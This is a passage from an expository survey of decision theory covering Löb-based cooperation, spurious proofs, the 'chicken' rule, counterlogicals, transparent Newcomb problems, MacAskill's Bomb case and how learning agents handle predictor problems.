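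Löb's theorem can also help agents. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) studies programs that read each other's code before playing. One of them, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. When two FairBots meet, if it is provable that both cooperate, then each finds a proof that the other cooperates, so both do. By Löb's theorem, it is therefore provable that both cooperate, so they do. *Math for AI safety* notes that this also works with a limit on proof length, if the limit is high enough.

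The conclusion of FairBot's proof is true because both players act on the proof. Likewise, the proof that leads an agent to take $5 has a true conclusion because the agent acts on it. Logic alone doesn't distinguish the two cases. We call the second proof spurious because we already know that the agent could have taken $10.

*Embedded Agency* argues that making the agent slightly uncertain of what it will do may not prevent spurious proofs, because an agent that is 95% sure it faces this choice can still go wrong within that 95%. In the comments on his 2012 post, Slepnev raises another problem for agents that occasionally act at random. If the agent in Newcomb's problem shares a random element with the predictor's model of it, whoever wrote the problem has told the agent where its copies are. If their random elements are separate, the agent still has to work out how it and the model are connected,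 which was the original problem.

### Doing what one has proved one will not do

A stranger remedy is more successful. If the agent ever proves that it won't perform some act, it immediately performs it. Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, calls this playing chicken with the universe and credits the basic idea to Nesov and himself. The agent also has an oracle, an imaginary device that tells it whether a statement has a proof of any length. It follows three steps:

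1. If its theory proves that it won't perform some act, it performs that act.
2. Otherwise, for each act, it finds a value that the theory proves the act leads to. If some act has no such value, it gives up.
3. It performs the act with the highest value.

An agent with a sound theory, which proves only truths, never uses the first step, because using it would make something the theory proved false. But the step still changes what the theory can prove. In the choice between $5 and $10, the theory can prove from the universe's code that taking $10 leads to 10. If it also proved P, it would prove that taking $10 leads to both 10 and 0, and therefore that the agent won't take $10. The agent would then take $10, the universe would output 10, and P would be false, so a sound theory doesn't prove P. The earlier argument fails at the start, because a proof of P no longer leads the agent to take $5.

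Slepnev uses the same reasoning for Newcomb's problem. The code shows that one-boxing leads to $1,000,000. If the theory also proved that it led to $42, it would prove that the agent won't take one box, but the agent would then take one box, so the theory would have proved something false. A sound theory therefore assigns $1,000,000 to one-boxing, $1,000 to two-boxing and no other values to either, and the agent takes one box.

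The agent's decision is then the best one in the clear sense that no other act has a higher provable value. But no computer can run the oracle, and the agent has no way to evaluate an act that has no provable value. A commenter suggested giving such acts a value of zero. Slepnev was reluctant to call the resulting choice optimal, because these cases often arise when several players have different payoffs, and he admitted having "no foothold at all" on such games. Soares and Fallenstein add that searching for proofs of a definite outcome is a problem if the environment is random.

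The rule also doesn't explain what makes a conditional spurious. One suggestion was to call "if P, then Q" spurious if the easiest way to prove it is to prove that P is false or that Q is true anyway. Slepnev replied that he could defeat this test by changing the formal system so that some proofs became longer. The test's result would then depend on the system's notation, which presumably doesn't affect whether the agent can have the $10.

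Nesov was impressed by the result at first, then less so. If we could find every place where the world program contains the agent, we could replace the agent there with an equivalent program whose act the theory can't predict. The theory would then give a coherent account of each act without any special rule. But finding all those places is difficult. The rule lets an agent make itself unpredictable to its own theory, but it isn't clear how to do the same for an agent we are only studying.

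Soares and Fallenstein show what goes wrong when a proof search evaluates a program other than itself. Three policies called High, Med and Low lead to outcomes worth 3, 2 and 1, and the program being evaluated always chooses Low. The search starts with the best outcome and looks for a policy that provably leads to it. Since the program provably doesn't choose Med, "if it chooses Med, the outcome is 3" is provable, and the search may recommend Med even though High is better. This can't happen when the search evaluates itself, because it would carry out any policy it had proved it wouldn't choose. Soares and Fallenstein ask whether a rock with "Low" written on it is also an agent. We can still say that High would have been better for the program that chose Low, but this method can't establish that.

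### The agent that simulates its predictor

Being better at prediction can also make an agent worse off. Soares and Fallenstein describe a game devised by Slepnev in which a person and a powerful agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets their own number in dollars; otherwise, both get nothing. The person knows that the agent will predict her number, so she writes 9. The agent predicts this and writes 1, which is the best it can do against a 9. She gets $9 because she can't predict the agent's number and so can't adjust her own in response to it.

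The same thing can happen in Newcomb's problem if the agent has much more computing power than the predictor. The predictor can't run the agent, but it can reason about the agent's code in general terms. The agent runs the predictor, learns what is in the closed box, and takes both boxes because that is worth $1,000 more. The predictor foresaw this, so the closed box is empty and the agent gets $1,000.

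The dependence disappears after the simulation, when the agent knows that agent2() returns 2 and can replace the first line of world2 with "closed = 0". It then proves that one-boxing leads to $0 and two-boxing to $1,000, and both statements are true. *agents that can predict their newcomb predictor* studies a formal version. A commenter there points out that the agent can't prove in its own theory that the predictor's theory is consistent. One could argue that the agent is right to take both boxes, since it has no proof that the predictor is reliable. The commenter still finds it worrying that the agent proves one-boxing leads to $0 and can't prove that it leads to $1,000,000.

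An agent with less computing power might have proved that the prediction matches its choice and taken the million. So the agent's conclusions about dependence vary with which facts it works out first, even though the world program stays the same.

Some people think the problem is badly posed. They want a world program to take a strategy as its input and return an outcome. The agent's decision theory reads the world program and produces a strategy, which is then given to the world program. A predictor is part of the world, so it may run the strategy but may not examine the decision theory that produced it. Without such a restriction, they argue, no decision theory could be correct, because for any theory, however ridiculous, someone could invent a problem that only its followers can win. One example is a world that pays a dollar if the source code of the agent's decision theory is a prime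 number. They would accept only problems that stay the same if the agent can rewrite itself after hearing the problem but before the world program starts.

Nesov objects that nobody can check whether a world program meets this condition. Suppose someone copies the agent's code, renames every symbol, scrambles it, runs it inside several layers of emulators and puts the result into a world with a few billion people. The program may still take a strategy as its official input, but its output also depends on the agent through the hidden copy. When his opponent suggested checking for undefined names, as any compiler does, Nesov replied that the copy doesn't contain any. His opponent then said the author of a world program can't include such a copy, because the agent's strategy doesn't exist yet. But copying the agent requires only its code, which already exists. As for the prime number, Nesov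 says the agent gets the same amount whatever it does, so it can recognise that its choice doesn't matter.

Slepnev takes a position between them. He thinks the problem is fair in one sense, because an agent would be rewarded for always taking one box but not for always taking both. He would like to define a class of fair worlds that includes it, but admits that this requires much more work.

The restriction is useful for stating problems because it gives us an outcome rule from the start, with strategies as the alternatives, and lets us compare decision theories without arguing about hidden copies. But it assumes that someone has already found everything in the world that varies with the agent's strategy, which is what Nesov's method was meant to do. An agent in the real world can't assume that its surroundings come with a correctly labelled input.

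*Difference between CDT and ADT/UDT as constant programs* suggests a way for the agent to avoid outsmarting itself. One part of the agent runs other programs, and another looks for proofs that two programs have the same output. The agent starts with low limits on both and raises them gradually. If the predictor is essentially the same program with less computing power, the agent should prove that their outputs match before it can finish simulating the predictor, and it then takes one box. This method depends on which result the agent finds first, and search order was also what allowed spurious proofs. It is also unclear how the method would work for a predictor whose code looks nothing like the agent's.

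In 2025, Nesov still thought there was no satisfactory account of how one program's behaviour influences another's in general, when neither program's code contains the other. In such a case, he said, one could describe the first program as controlling the second, or the second as analysing the first. A one-boxer would describe the agent as controlling its predictor, while a two-boxer would describe the predictor as analysing the agent.

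## Alternatives that are logically impossible

A program without inputs has only one possible output. If it outputs 1, then "it outputs 2" is false in the same way as 6288 + 1048 = 7337, and no change to the past or to the laws of nature would make it true. An agent that follows FDT still has to ask what would happen if its decision function returned something else. A counterfactual like this, whose "if" part is logically or mathematically impossible, is called a counterlogical.

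Standard (classical) logic doesn't help here because everything follows from a contradiction. Say a calculation shows that the program outputs 1, but the agent supposes that it outputs 2. Since it outputs 1, the sentence "it outputs 1 or the closed box is full" is true. By the supposition, it doesn't output 1, so the box is full. The same steps prove that the box is empty. Lewis's nearest worlds don't help either, because there is no possible world where the program outputs 2, so every counterfactual that starts with "if it output 2" is true by default.

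To be useful in a decision, a theory has to make some counterlogicals false, because an agent can't compare acts if each one leads to every outcome. The theory also has to specify what changes along with the agent's output, such as the predictor's forecast, and what stays the same, such as Fred's genes. The agent has to be able to determine this before it knows what it will do. Agents that search for proofs work only as long as they can't prove which act they will perform.

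### Whether the agent has to suppose something impossible

Suppose the winning number in a lottery is 7. "If the winning number had been even" could mean "if 7 had been even", which is impossible, or "if an even number had won", which is possible. Kocurek points out that "if the agent's algorithm had recommended two boxes" is ambiguous in the same way. It could mean that the function the agent actually computes had a different output, which is impossible because its output is a mathematical fact. Or it could mean that she computed a different function, one that recommends two boxes, which is possible.

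Kocurek thinks the second reading is enough for one-boxing in Newcomb's problem and for smoking in the lesion case. It also suits people better, because they don't know which function they compute. But an artificial agent may have read its own source code and be certain that it would run this code whatever the code returned. Such an agent needs counterlogicals, and so does an agent who wants a reason to cooperate with an independently made copy.

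Yudkowsky and Soares regard the difficulty as technical rather than philosophical. They point out that mathematicians comfortably reason about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. (The conjecture says that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2.) The agent's task may be easier, because the agent only has to answer questions such as how a predictor's forecast would change.

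This is more encouraging for an agent that hasn't worked out its own output than for one that has. Anyone who knows that somebody killed Kennedy should accept "if Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did", but most people reject "if Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have". Mathematicians who work on an open conjecture use sentences of the first kind. An agent that knows its function returns 1 needs a sentence of the second kind, about what would have happened if the function had returned 2.

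Yudkowsky and Soares also give an example of this harder kind. They say that if Fermat's last theorem were false, we should expect elliptic curves to have different properties. The theorem has been proved, so it can't be false. Their claim still sounds right because the known proof shows that a counterexample to the theorem would give rise to an elliptic curve that can't exist. Nobody has a comparable proof that connects an agent's output to everything else the agent cares about.

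### Worlds where some logic fails

Several philosophers have extended Lewis's account by adding impossible worlds, in which some law of logic or mathematics fails. Yudkowsky and Soares cite work of this kind by Jens Christian Bjerring. On this account, "If the program output 2, the agent would get $1,000" is true if the agent gets $1,000 in the nearest world, possible or impossible, where the program outputs 2. An impossible world can contain one contradiction without containing all of them, so some counterlogicals are false.

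It is hard to decide which impossible world is nearest. Suppose the agent in Newcomb's problem runs a program that returns "one box", and the predictor has run the same program on another computer. In one impossible world, the agent's run returns "both boxes" while the predictor's run still returns "one box", though neither computer has malfunctioned, and the agent gets $1,001,000. In another, both runs return "both boxes" and the agent gets $1,000. Taking one box gets the agent $1,000,000, so the agent should take both boxes if the first world is nearer and one box if the second is. People who accept impossible worlds can therefore still disagree about whether to take one box or both.

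Soares and Fallenstein ask which laws of logic an algorithm would break by returning something other than its actual output, and how this would affect other logical statements. They aren't sure that these questions mean anything.

According to Kocurek, Schwarz also worried that supposing something impossible could break the rules of probability, which expected utility relies on. If the agent supposes that a sentence and its negation are both true, each seems to get a probability of 1, but the two probabilities must add up to 1. Kocurek answers that negation in the agent's own language may behave oddly under an impossible supposition, while negation in the language of the theorist who describes the agent always behaves classically. The rules of probability are stated in the theorist's language, so they still hold.

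This reply removes the formal obstacle and also suggests an account that doesn't need impossible worlds. When we evaluate "If Pluto were a planet, there would be nine planets", we use the word "planet" differently, and we can easily tell what would then be true to say. Kocurek proposes that counterlogicals work in much the same way. The agent looks for another interpretation of the terms that makes the "if" part true, then checks whether the rest is also true under that interpretation. He admits that only some reinterpretations are reasonable and that context determines which. An agent can reinterpret "the program outputs 2" to include the predictor's run or to exclude it, and the agent still needs a reason to prefer one interpretation.

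*My Current Take on Counterfactuals* mentions a cruder option, in which the agent follows the rules of logic only loosely inside a counterfactual. The post instead looks for solutions in which anything the agent proves gets probability 1 and anything it refutes gets 0. This is partly because loosening the rules only for counterfactuals would need a more principled reason.

### Two transparent boxes

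An agent can face an impossible alternative without reading her own code. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, she can see into both boxes before she chooses. The first box holds $1,000. The predictor put $1,000,000 in the second if and only if it forecast that she would take only that box on seeing both full. If she sees the million and the predictor is perfect, she will take only the second box, and her taking both would contradict the setup.

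With a predictor that is right 99% of the time, both acts are possible. Under CDT and EDT, she should take both boxes, because that gets her $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. Many people agree, including some who would take one box in the ordinary version. Kocurek says that doing anything else seems to give up money she could have. Gallow argues in *Decision and foreknowledge* that knowing the consequences in advance creates no new problem for CDT. He thinks some of the supposed problems are instead problems for our theories of how to suppose that something is the case.

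Under FDT, she should take one box even though she can see the million. She compares the outputs of her decision function on the input "both full", and doesn't treat what she sees as settled. If she would take both boxes on finding the second one empty, the values are:

- One box on seeing both full: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010
- Both boxes on seeing both full: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

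Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with a case of Derek Parfit's. A driver finds a hitchhiker dying in the desert and will take him to the city only if she believes his promise to pay her $1,000 there. She detects lies with 99% accuracy. Once he reaches the city, paying gains him nothing, but if he were someone who wouldn't pay, she would probably have left him to die. Many people think he should pay, and Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the two problems have exactly the same structure. They add that an agent who follows EDT would pay for a blindfold to avoid seeing into the second box, because seeing the money would lead the agent to take both boxes.

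These are good reasons to want to be someone who takes one box. They are less persuasive to someone already looking at the million, who has to give weight to a case in which the box is empty even though she can see that it is full. The same issue came up in counterfactual mugging, where the agent knows the coin landed tails.

### Which mathematical facts change together

In *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)* (2010), Gary Drescher asks what "depends" means in timeless decision theory, Yudkowsky's forerunner of FDT. In that theory, an agent treats its choice as determining its own computation and every computation that depends on it. Drescher uses a variant of the transparent boxes to show that too much depends on a decision if logic alone defines dependence.

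In the variant, the predictor considers two claims. One is that the agent takes a single box if she sees the million. The other is a mathematical claim that she can't check, such as that some very distant digit of pi is zero, and she gives it a probability of 0.1. The predictor fills the second box if and only if exactly one of the claims is true. The agent knows this rule, and she sees the million.

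She can infer that the digit isn't zero if she takes one box, and that it is zero if she takes both. If an outcome depends on her choice whenever she can infer it from that choice, then the digit of pi depends on her choice. The million is there in either case, so she takes both boxes. But an agent who does this finds the million only when the digit is zero. Her expected payoff before she looks is 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000, including the $1,000 she collects when the second box is empty. An agent who would take one box on seeing the million expects 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $1,000 = $900,100.

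The digit seems to depend on the agent because logical inference works in both directions. If earthquakes set off an alarm, we can infer the alarm from an earthquake or an earthquake from the alarm, but silencing the alarm doesn't prevent earthquakes. A causal graph records that the earthquake causes the alarm and not the reverse. The statement "at least one of these claims is true" has no such direction, because if either claim is false, we can infer that the other is true.

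Yudkowsky suggested two ways to supply a direction: construct a complete graph of which mathematical facts make others true, or separate what the agent learns by mathematical reasoning from what she learns by looking. She knows only from seeing a full box that exactly one claim is true, so the box should be a node with arrows to it from both claims. If she supposes that she takes both boxes, the digit of pi stays as it was and the box is probably empty, so she takes one box.

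Drescher doubted both ideas. He asked what would prevent a graph of mathematical facts from containing cycles, and whether one mathematical fact can cause another. He added that if an agent could detect such links, it could use that ability directly to make its decisions. He also wasn't convinced that the two sources of mathematical knowledge differ in a way that matters. For example, someone who reads a sum off a calculator learns mathematics by looking at a physical object.

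Yudkowsky's second idea gives a sensible answer in this case, but it needs a special rule that anything the agent learns from the consequences of her own decision stays in the causal part of the graph. He said he only hoped that the rule would follow from something more elegant. Seven years later, he and Soares still had no definition of what it means to suppose that a false mathematical claim is true.

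### Two descriptions of the same game

In *Logical Counterfactuals & the Cooperation Game*, Chris Leong analyzes the problem in terms of what the agent knows. Two players each choose A or B. Each gets 10 if both choose A and nothing otherwise. Player 1 is going to choose A. Someone tells Player 2 either that both players will inevitably make the same choice or that Player 1 will choose A.

| What Player 2 learns | If she chooses A | If she chooses B |
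|---|---|---|
| Both will make the same choice | Player 1 chooses A; 10 each | Player 1 chooses B; 0 each |
| Player 1 will choose A | Player 1 chooses A; 10 each | Player 1 chooses A; 0 each |

Player 2 chooses A whichever statement she hears, so both statements are true. The two situations differ physically only in what she hears, yet Player 1's choice varies with hers in the first row and stays fixed in the second. Leong concludes that counterlogicals are more about what the agent knows than about the state of the universe. A commenter objects that guaranteeing a match removes some outcomes from the game, so the two statements describe different games in similar words.

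The example works because A is the best answer to both statements. Suppose instead that each player gets 20 if both choose B. If Player 2 hears that the choices will match, she chooses B. If Player 1 is a copy of her, he also chooses B and they get 20 each. If he is a machine that can only choose A, they get nothing, and what she heard was false. So whether someone can truthfully tell her that the choices will match depends on how the players are connected. She models the other player based on what she knows, but her model can still be wrong.

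### Erasing what the agent knows

Player 2's information in the cooperation game is consistent with both of her acts, but an agent facing transparent boxes and a perfect predictor has information consistent with only one. In *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals*, Leong (2019) proposes that such an agent should imagine knowing less, until what remains is consistent with several acts. He contrasts this with CDT's method, which changes the act and nothing before it, so that in the alternative a defector remains a defector until the moment she "magically" cooperates.

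For the transparent boxes, the agent erases what she knows about her decision and also the fact that she sees the million, because it reveals her decision. That leaves two consistent stories. In one, she takes a single box and gets $1,000,000. In the other, she finds the second box empty, takes both and gets $1,000. The first story is better. Some agents perform any act that they have proved they won't perform. Leong regards this as a trick that serves the same purpose, because such an agent acts as though it had forgotten what it proved.

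The predictor has to forecast what the agent would do on seeing the million, which he notes is a slight problem because an agent who would take both boxes never sees it if the predictor is perfect. He therefore has the predictor simulate her response to an *input* that represents a full box. This is a reasonable solution, since one can run a program on an input that it will never receive.

Erasing too much can also leave an option without a single value. Suppose that after taking one box, the agent can choose between $1,000 and $2,000 more, and after taking both, between nothing and $10 million more. If she forgets that she prefers more money, some of the one-boxers she imagines end up with $1,000 more and others with $2,000. Leong solves this by comparing policies that cover all three choices. The best policy is to take both boxes and then the $10 million.

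The more serious objection is that the verdict depends on what the agent erases and when. Leong doesn't think an agent needs to erase anything if several acts are already consistent with what she knows. With a 99% reliable predictor, she can see the million and still take one box or both, and taking both gets her $1,000 more. With a perfect predictor, she has to erase what she sees, and then taking one box is better. It would be odd if the last 1% of accuracy reversed the advice. The agent could avoid this by erasing what she sees in both cases, but she would need a reason other than consistency.

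Leong also starts from a causal model that already identifies the agent. He counts this as an advantage, because the agent doesn't have to find every dependence among the atoms of the universe. But the model then has to represent the predictor's forecast as changing with the agent, and a two-boxer would still hold that forecast fixed.

### Doing without impossible alternatives

Another option is to deny that there are any facts about what would have happened. On this view, there is only what the agent does and observes. An agent that hasn't decided yet can still use ordinary conditionals to compare its acts, as Slepnev's proof-searching agent does. But an engineer who has already run the program and seen its output can't use those conditionals to tell whether it chose badly, which is often what she wants to know.

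A commenter on the cooperation game suggests that the agent should look for a decision that leads to winning if the agent provably makes it, rather than ask about the consequences of acts. The agent then draws no conclusions from acts it doesn't perform. But this sorts outcomes only into winning and not winning, and the commenter thinks that getting back to maximising utility is harder than in other approaches.

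Another approach is to hold fixed what each program returns and let the robot's code vary. Suppose a robot reads that its source code is A and then turns left. Later it runs A on the same observations, and A returns "left". If the robot had turned right with the same code, A would have had to return "right", which is impossible. But we can suppose instead that if the robot had turned right, its code would have been B, and it would have read B. Its programmers would have written B, and something earlier would have led them to do so. This alternative is consistent, but it has the drawback that what the robot reads at the start depends on its whole policy, including what it does later.

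This is backtracking, and its usual drawback is that the worlds where the programmers wrote different code may also differ from ours in other ways. Suppose turning left has always paid $10 and turning right would pay $5. If the robot thinks that turning right pays $5 in 90% of the worlds where its code turns right and $100 in the other 10%, it values turning right at 0.9 × $5 + 0.1 × $100 = $14.50. It turns right and gets $5 instead of $10. Fred makes a similar mistake when he gives up smoking.

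A defender of imagining different code can reply that keeping the code fixed is stranger, because we then have to imagine that a program built to maximise money returns the worse act. It is much easier to believe that a robot which turned right wasn't maximising money. That is probably the best explanation of why a robot turned right, but the robot needs to calculate how much money it would get by turning right, which is a different question.

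### Fitting a theory to our intuitions

Suppose someone found a logic in which a contradiction doesn't imply everything, and which allowed exactly the inferences about impossible outputs that seem right to us. Some people would still be dissatisfied, because it would only summarise verdicts we had already reached, so we would have no reason to trust it in a new case. They want an account of what counterlogicals mean, from which the right inferences would follow.

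The objection counts against the logic, but supplying a meaning doesn't fully answer it. We can adjust a measure of nearness between impossible worlds until it gives the verdicts we like, just as we can adjust a list of permitted inferences. One-boxers would adjust the measure so that the prediction varied with the act, while two-boxers would adjust it to keep the prediction fixed.

Fitting a theory to intuitions can be reasonable, because people have only their own reasoning with which to check a theory of reasoning. A theory that fits the easy cases can guide us in hard ones if it is simple enough that we couldn't have tailored it to each case. Everyone agrees that a second calculator would show a different sum if arithmetic were different, and that the colour of a calculator in Paris has no bearing on the colour of one in Tokyo. But many rules give these verdicts and still differ on near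 copies, rough predictors and boxes that the agent can see into.

Kocurek suggests that artificial agents could learn which graphs or measures of nearness give them the most utility in a range of typical scenarios. We would then judge the theory by its results instead of by intuitions, though he would still like an account of how an agent should judge a counterlogical. Someone also has to write the scenarios and specify how much utility each act yields. *Embedded Agency* points out that, from outside, we have already defined the problem as a function of the agent. The agent inside the problem can't observe that function.

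## Tests for choosing the alternatives

One-boxers and two-boxers can each write an outcome rule that gives the verdicts they like, so they need a test they both accept to settle the argument. People have proposed that an agent should vary only what she controls, follow the rule whose followers do best, learn the rule from experience, or choose it to suit her purpose.

### What the agent controls

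Fred controls whether he smokes but not which genes he has. If his alternatives should differ only in what he controls, he should hold the gene fixed and smoke. This test explains Fred's case well, and people on both sides of Newcomb's problem can accept it. A two-boxer thinks the agent controls her physical action but not the prediction, while a one-boxer thinks the agent controls the result of her reasoning, which the predictor worked out in advance.

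To decide who is right, we need to know what control is. We ordinarily say that someone controls a thing when it would be different if she chose differently. This is itself a dependence claim, so it already requires a set of alternatives and an outcome rule.

Defining control physically, so that an agent controls whatever a physical process from her body reaches, has counterexamples. The definition does imply that she has no control over the prediction or over a copy in another room. But it also implies that a lifeguard who stays in his chair while a swimmer drowns had no control over whether she drowned, because no process runs from him to her. He did have control, and the natural explanation is that he would have saved her if he had gone in, which relies on dependence again. A process can also reach an outcome without giving anyone control over it, as when someone throws a rock at a window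 that another rock is about to break.

Timing doesn't supply a definition either. Lewis pointed out that CDT would still recommend taking both boxes if the prediction came after the agent's choice, provided that her act had no effect on the prediction. So a two-boxer's argument can't depend on the money already being there.

If we say instead that an agent controls whatever reliably matches her choices, she controls the contents of the closed box. But by that definition, Fred may control his genes. The control test works when people already agree about what influences what, as they do in most ordinary decisions. In Newcomb's problem, each side's view of control comes from its own outcome rule.

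### Who ends up rich

One-boxers often ask two-boxers, "Why ain'cha rich?" Comparing their winnings seems like a neutral test, since anyone can count money. Suppose 1,000 people take one box, 1,000 take both, and the predictor correctly predicts 90% of the choices in each group.

| | Closed box full | Closed box empty | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxers | 900 people get $1,000,000 | 100 people get $0 | $900,000 |
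| Two-boxers | 100 people get $1,001,000 | 900 people get $1,000 | $101,000 |

On average, the one-boxers are $799,000 richer than the two-boxers. But among people whose closed box was full, the two-boxers are $1,000 richer, and the same is true among people whose closed box was empty. To say who did better, we first have to decide whether to compare only people who faced the same prediction, which is the original disagreement about what to hold fixed.

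In *Success-First Decision Theories*, Greene (2018) argues that decision theorists should work like experimental scientists, with thought experiments in place of trials. Just as a drug researcher varies the treatment and measures its effect on the disease, a decision theorist should vary something and measure how well agents do. Greene thinks the dispute over Newcomb's problem is about what to vary.

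| What the experiment varies | What it holds fixed | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Smoking lesion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The act | Whatever the act doesn't cause | Both boxes | Both boxes | Smoke |
| The act | Only what the act gives no evidence about | One box | Both boxes | Smoke only if the tickle defence works |
| The agent's decision theory | Whatever the theory doesn't cause | One box | One box | Smoke |

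Greene prefers to vary the decision theory. False beliefs, poor abilities and bad luck can all keep a person from her goals, but he finds it odd to count her rationality as another obstacle. He also thinks results can support a rule that nobody knows how to derive from axioms. In one of Thomas Schelling's experiments, two people in separate rooms win a prize if they name the same side of a coin. Standard game theory gives them no reason to prefer either side. Choosing at random wins half the time, but most people say "heads" and so win much more often.

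Schwarz takes the opposite view of the transparent boxes, that taking both is rational because it guarantees $1,000 more, even though almost everyone who irrationally takes one leaves with a million. Greene thinks a two-boxer can consistently say this, but shouldn't add that the predictor rewards irrationality, since it rewards people it expects to take one box, whatever their reasons.

Even if we agree to vary the decision theory, we still have to decide when the experiment starts. Greene starts it when the agent can first adopt a theory. If the predictor made its forecast before the agent was born, no theory she adopts can influence that forecast. In his view, an experiment that varied the forecast anyway would test whatever produced the agent, not her rationality.

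The starting point matters a great deal in Christopher Meacham's theory, under which an agent should follow the strategy she would have chosen for herself before she had any evidence. Greene imagines that the predictor makes its forecast at noon on 1 July 2017. If the predictor is almost perfect, committing to one box gains her about $999,000 if she does it before noon and loses her $1,000 if she does it afterwards. So she should commit if she thinks the probability that it is before noon is greater than 0.001. But an agent without any evidence doesn't know the date, and Greene doubts that she has a definite probability for it.

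### Fair problems and the Bomb

How well a theory does also depends on which problems its followers face. If a demon killed everyone who followed CDT, CDT would be a disastrous theory to hold, but we would learn little about its merits. Greene compares judging CDT by this case to judging a flu treatment after someone has poisoned all the patients who received it and nobody else. He therefore excludes problems in which the reward essentially refers to the agent's decision theory. Newcomb's problem is still allowed, because its reward refers only to a predicted act.

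Yudkowsky and Soares impose a similar restriction. They say that FDT appears to do better than CDT and EDT in all "fair" problems, where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in the problem at hand. But people disagree about what the outcome depends on. A one-boxer thinks the contents of the closed box depend on what the agent does, by way of the prediction, while a two-boxer thinks they depend on an earlier brain scan and on nothing she does now. We can't use fair problems to choose an outcome rule if we need an outcome rule to tell which problems are fair. Greene's version avoids much of this trouble, because we can often see whether a reward refers to a theory without first settling what the outcome depends on. But it only excludes problems, and we still have to decide how to compare agents in the ones that remain.

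In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill objects that Yudkowsky and Soares can't define the class of fair problems. He adds that they beg the question when they say FDT does better in the classic cases, since causal decision theorists think taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem gets the agent more expected utility. He also describes Bomb, a case that is much harder for FDT than Newcomb's problem.

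In Bomb, the agent must take one of two open boxes. If she takes Left and there is a bomb in it, she will burn slowly to death. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated her to predict which box she would take. It put a bomb in Left if it predicted she would take Right, and put nothing there if it predicted she would take Left. It makes a mistake once in a trillion trillion cases. The agent finds a bomb in Left and a note that the predictor expected her to take Right. She is the last person in the universe and will never face another predictor.

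Under CDT and EDT, she should pay the $100. Under FDT, she should take Left, because if her decision function returned "Left", the simulation would almost certainly have returned it too and there would be no bomb. MacAskill thinks taking Left violates a basic principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, an agent who is certain which state she is in and what each act will get her should choose the act that gets her the most.

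FDT's policy has the lower expected cost if we calculate from before the forecast. An agent whose policy is to take Left even on seeing a bomb loses nothing unless the predictor makes a mistake. An agent whose policy is to take Right almost always pays $100. If burning to death is as bad as losing *D* dollars, the first policy has an expected cost of *D*/10²⁴, so it is better as long as *D* is below $10²⁶. Few people would agree to burn to death for any sum of money, but many would drive across town to save $100, at a far greater risk of dying than one in a trillion trillion.

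Which agents do better therefore depends, again, on which group we look at. Among all the agents who enter the predictor's set-up, those who would take Left nearly always do better. But among agents who see a bomb, those who take Right do better, because those who take Left burn to death.

Replying to MacAskill, Demski defends the comparison of all the agents. He thinks a decision problem should always specify how agents come to face it, and that we should judge agents by how they do across that whole process. By this standard, the agent who finds the bomb has made an excellent bet and been extremely unlucky. The weakness in comparing her choice to a bet is that a gambler who has lost can't get her money back, whereas this agent can still save her life for $100.

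Another commenter points out that MacAskill doesn't specify what the simulated agent saw. If she saw an empty Left box, she would have taken it. In that case, an agent who finds a bomb knows that the predictor made a mistake, and even an updateless agent would take Right. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as “commitment theory”* (2026) rules out this reading by having the predictor forecast what the agent would do on seeing the bomb.

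In that version, the case is a strong objection to following FDT once you can see the bomb, but a much weaker objection to building an agent that would take Left, because a designer who acts before the forecast can still affect whether there is a bomb.

### Learning the rule from experience

After a single decision, we see the outcome of only one alternative. If many people face similar decisions, we can compare those who chose differently, but the groups may also differ in other ways. Suppose half of all people smoke, so 11% of the population has Fred's gene. The gene is still ten times as common among smokers as among non-smokers. If a researcher instead tosses a coin to decide who smokes, about 11% of each group will have the gene and the cancer rates will be about the same. The trial shows that smoking doesn't raise the average risk of cancer, even if nobody knows about the gene. It tells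 us much more about Fred's decision than a single observation would, provided that Fred is similar to the people in the trial.

We could run the same trial on Newcomb's problem. After the predictor has filled the boxes, we flip a fair coin to decide whether each participant takes one box or both. If the predictor can't foresee how the coin will land, the closed box will be full equally often in both groups, and the two-boxers will do $1,000 better on average. A one-boxer will object that the trial removed the link between choice and prediction that she cares about, because no participant reasoned their way to a choice. The predictor might also leave the closed box empty whenever it foresees that a coin will decide. Every participant would then find it empty, and we would learn nothing about people who make up their own minds.

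A researcher could instead randomise the agents' programs before the predictor examines them. Half the agents receive a program that takes one box, and the other half receive one that takes both. With a reliable predictor, the one-boxing group does far better on average. Both trials are sound, but the coin toss measures the effect of the act, while installing programs measures the effect of the agent's makeup. The researcher therefore has to decide what to vary before collecting any data.

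The same thing happens when an agent experiments on itself. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which acts bring the most reward. Suppose such a program usually takes one box but tries taking both 1% of the time, and the predictor knows its usual behaviour but can't foresee when it will experiment. The closed box is full, so the program gets $1,001,000 when it takes both boxes and $1,000,000 when it takes one, and it starts taking both. The predictor then leaves the box empty. The program now gets $1,000 for taking both and nothing for taking one, so it keeps taking both and never gets the million again.

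One-boxing is not *ratifiable* for this program, meaning that once the program has adopted it, the other act looks better. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) cites a 2021 result by Bell and colleagues that, in problems like this, programs that learn the values of acts can't settle on a policy that isn't ratifiable, so they may miss the best policy. A program that instead followed each policy for a thousand rounds and compared the averages would learn to take one box. The first program counts each round as a trial of an act, while the second counts a thousand rounds as a single trial of a policy, and their experience doesn't determine which way to divide the rounds.

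Randomising can also be one of the agent's options. In a case that Greene takes from Ahmed, Death has predicted whether the agent will go to Damascus or Aleppo and is waiting in the city he predicted. She can choose a city herself, or pay $1 to let a coin choose, and Death can't predict the coin. About half the people who pay survive, while nearly everyone who chooses without the coin dies, so she seems to have an excellent reason to pay. But if we look only at the effects of her act, going to Damascus after a coin toss has the same effects as going there without one, except that she loses a dollar.

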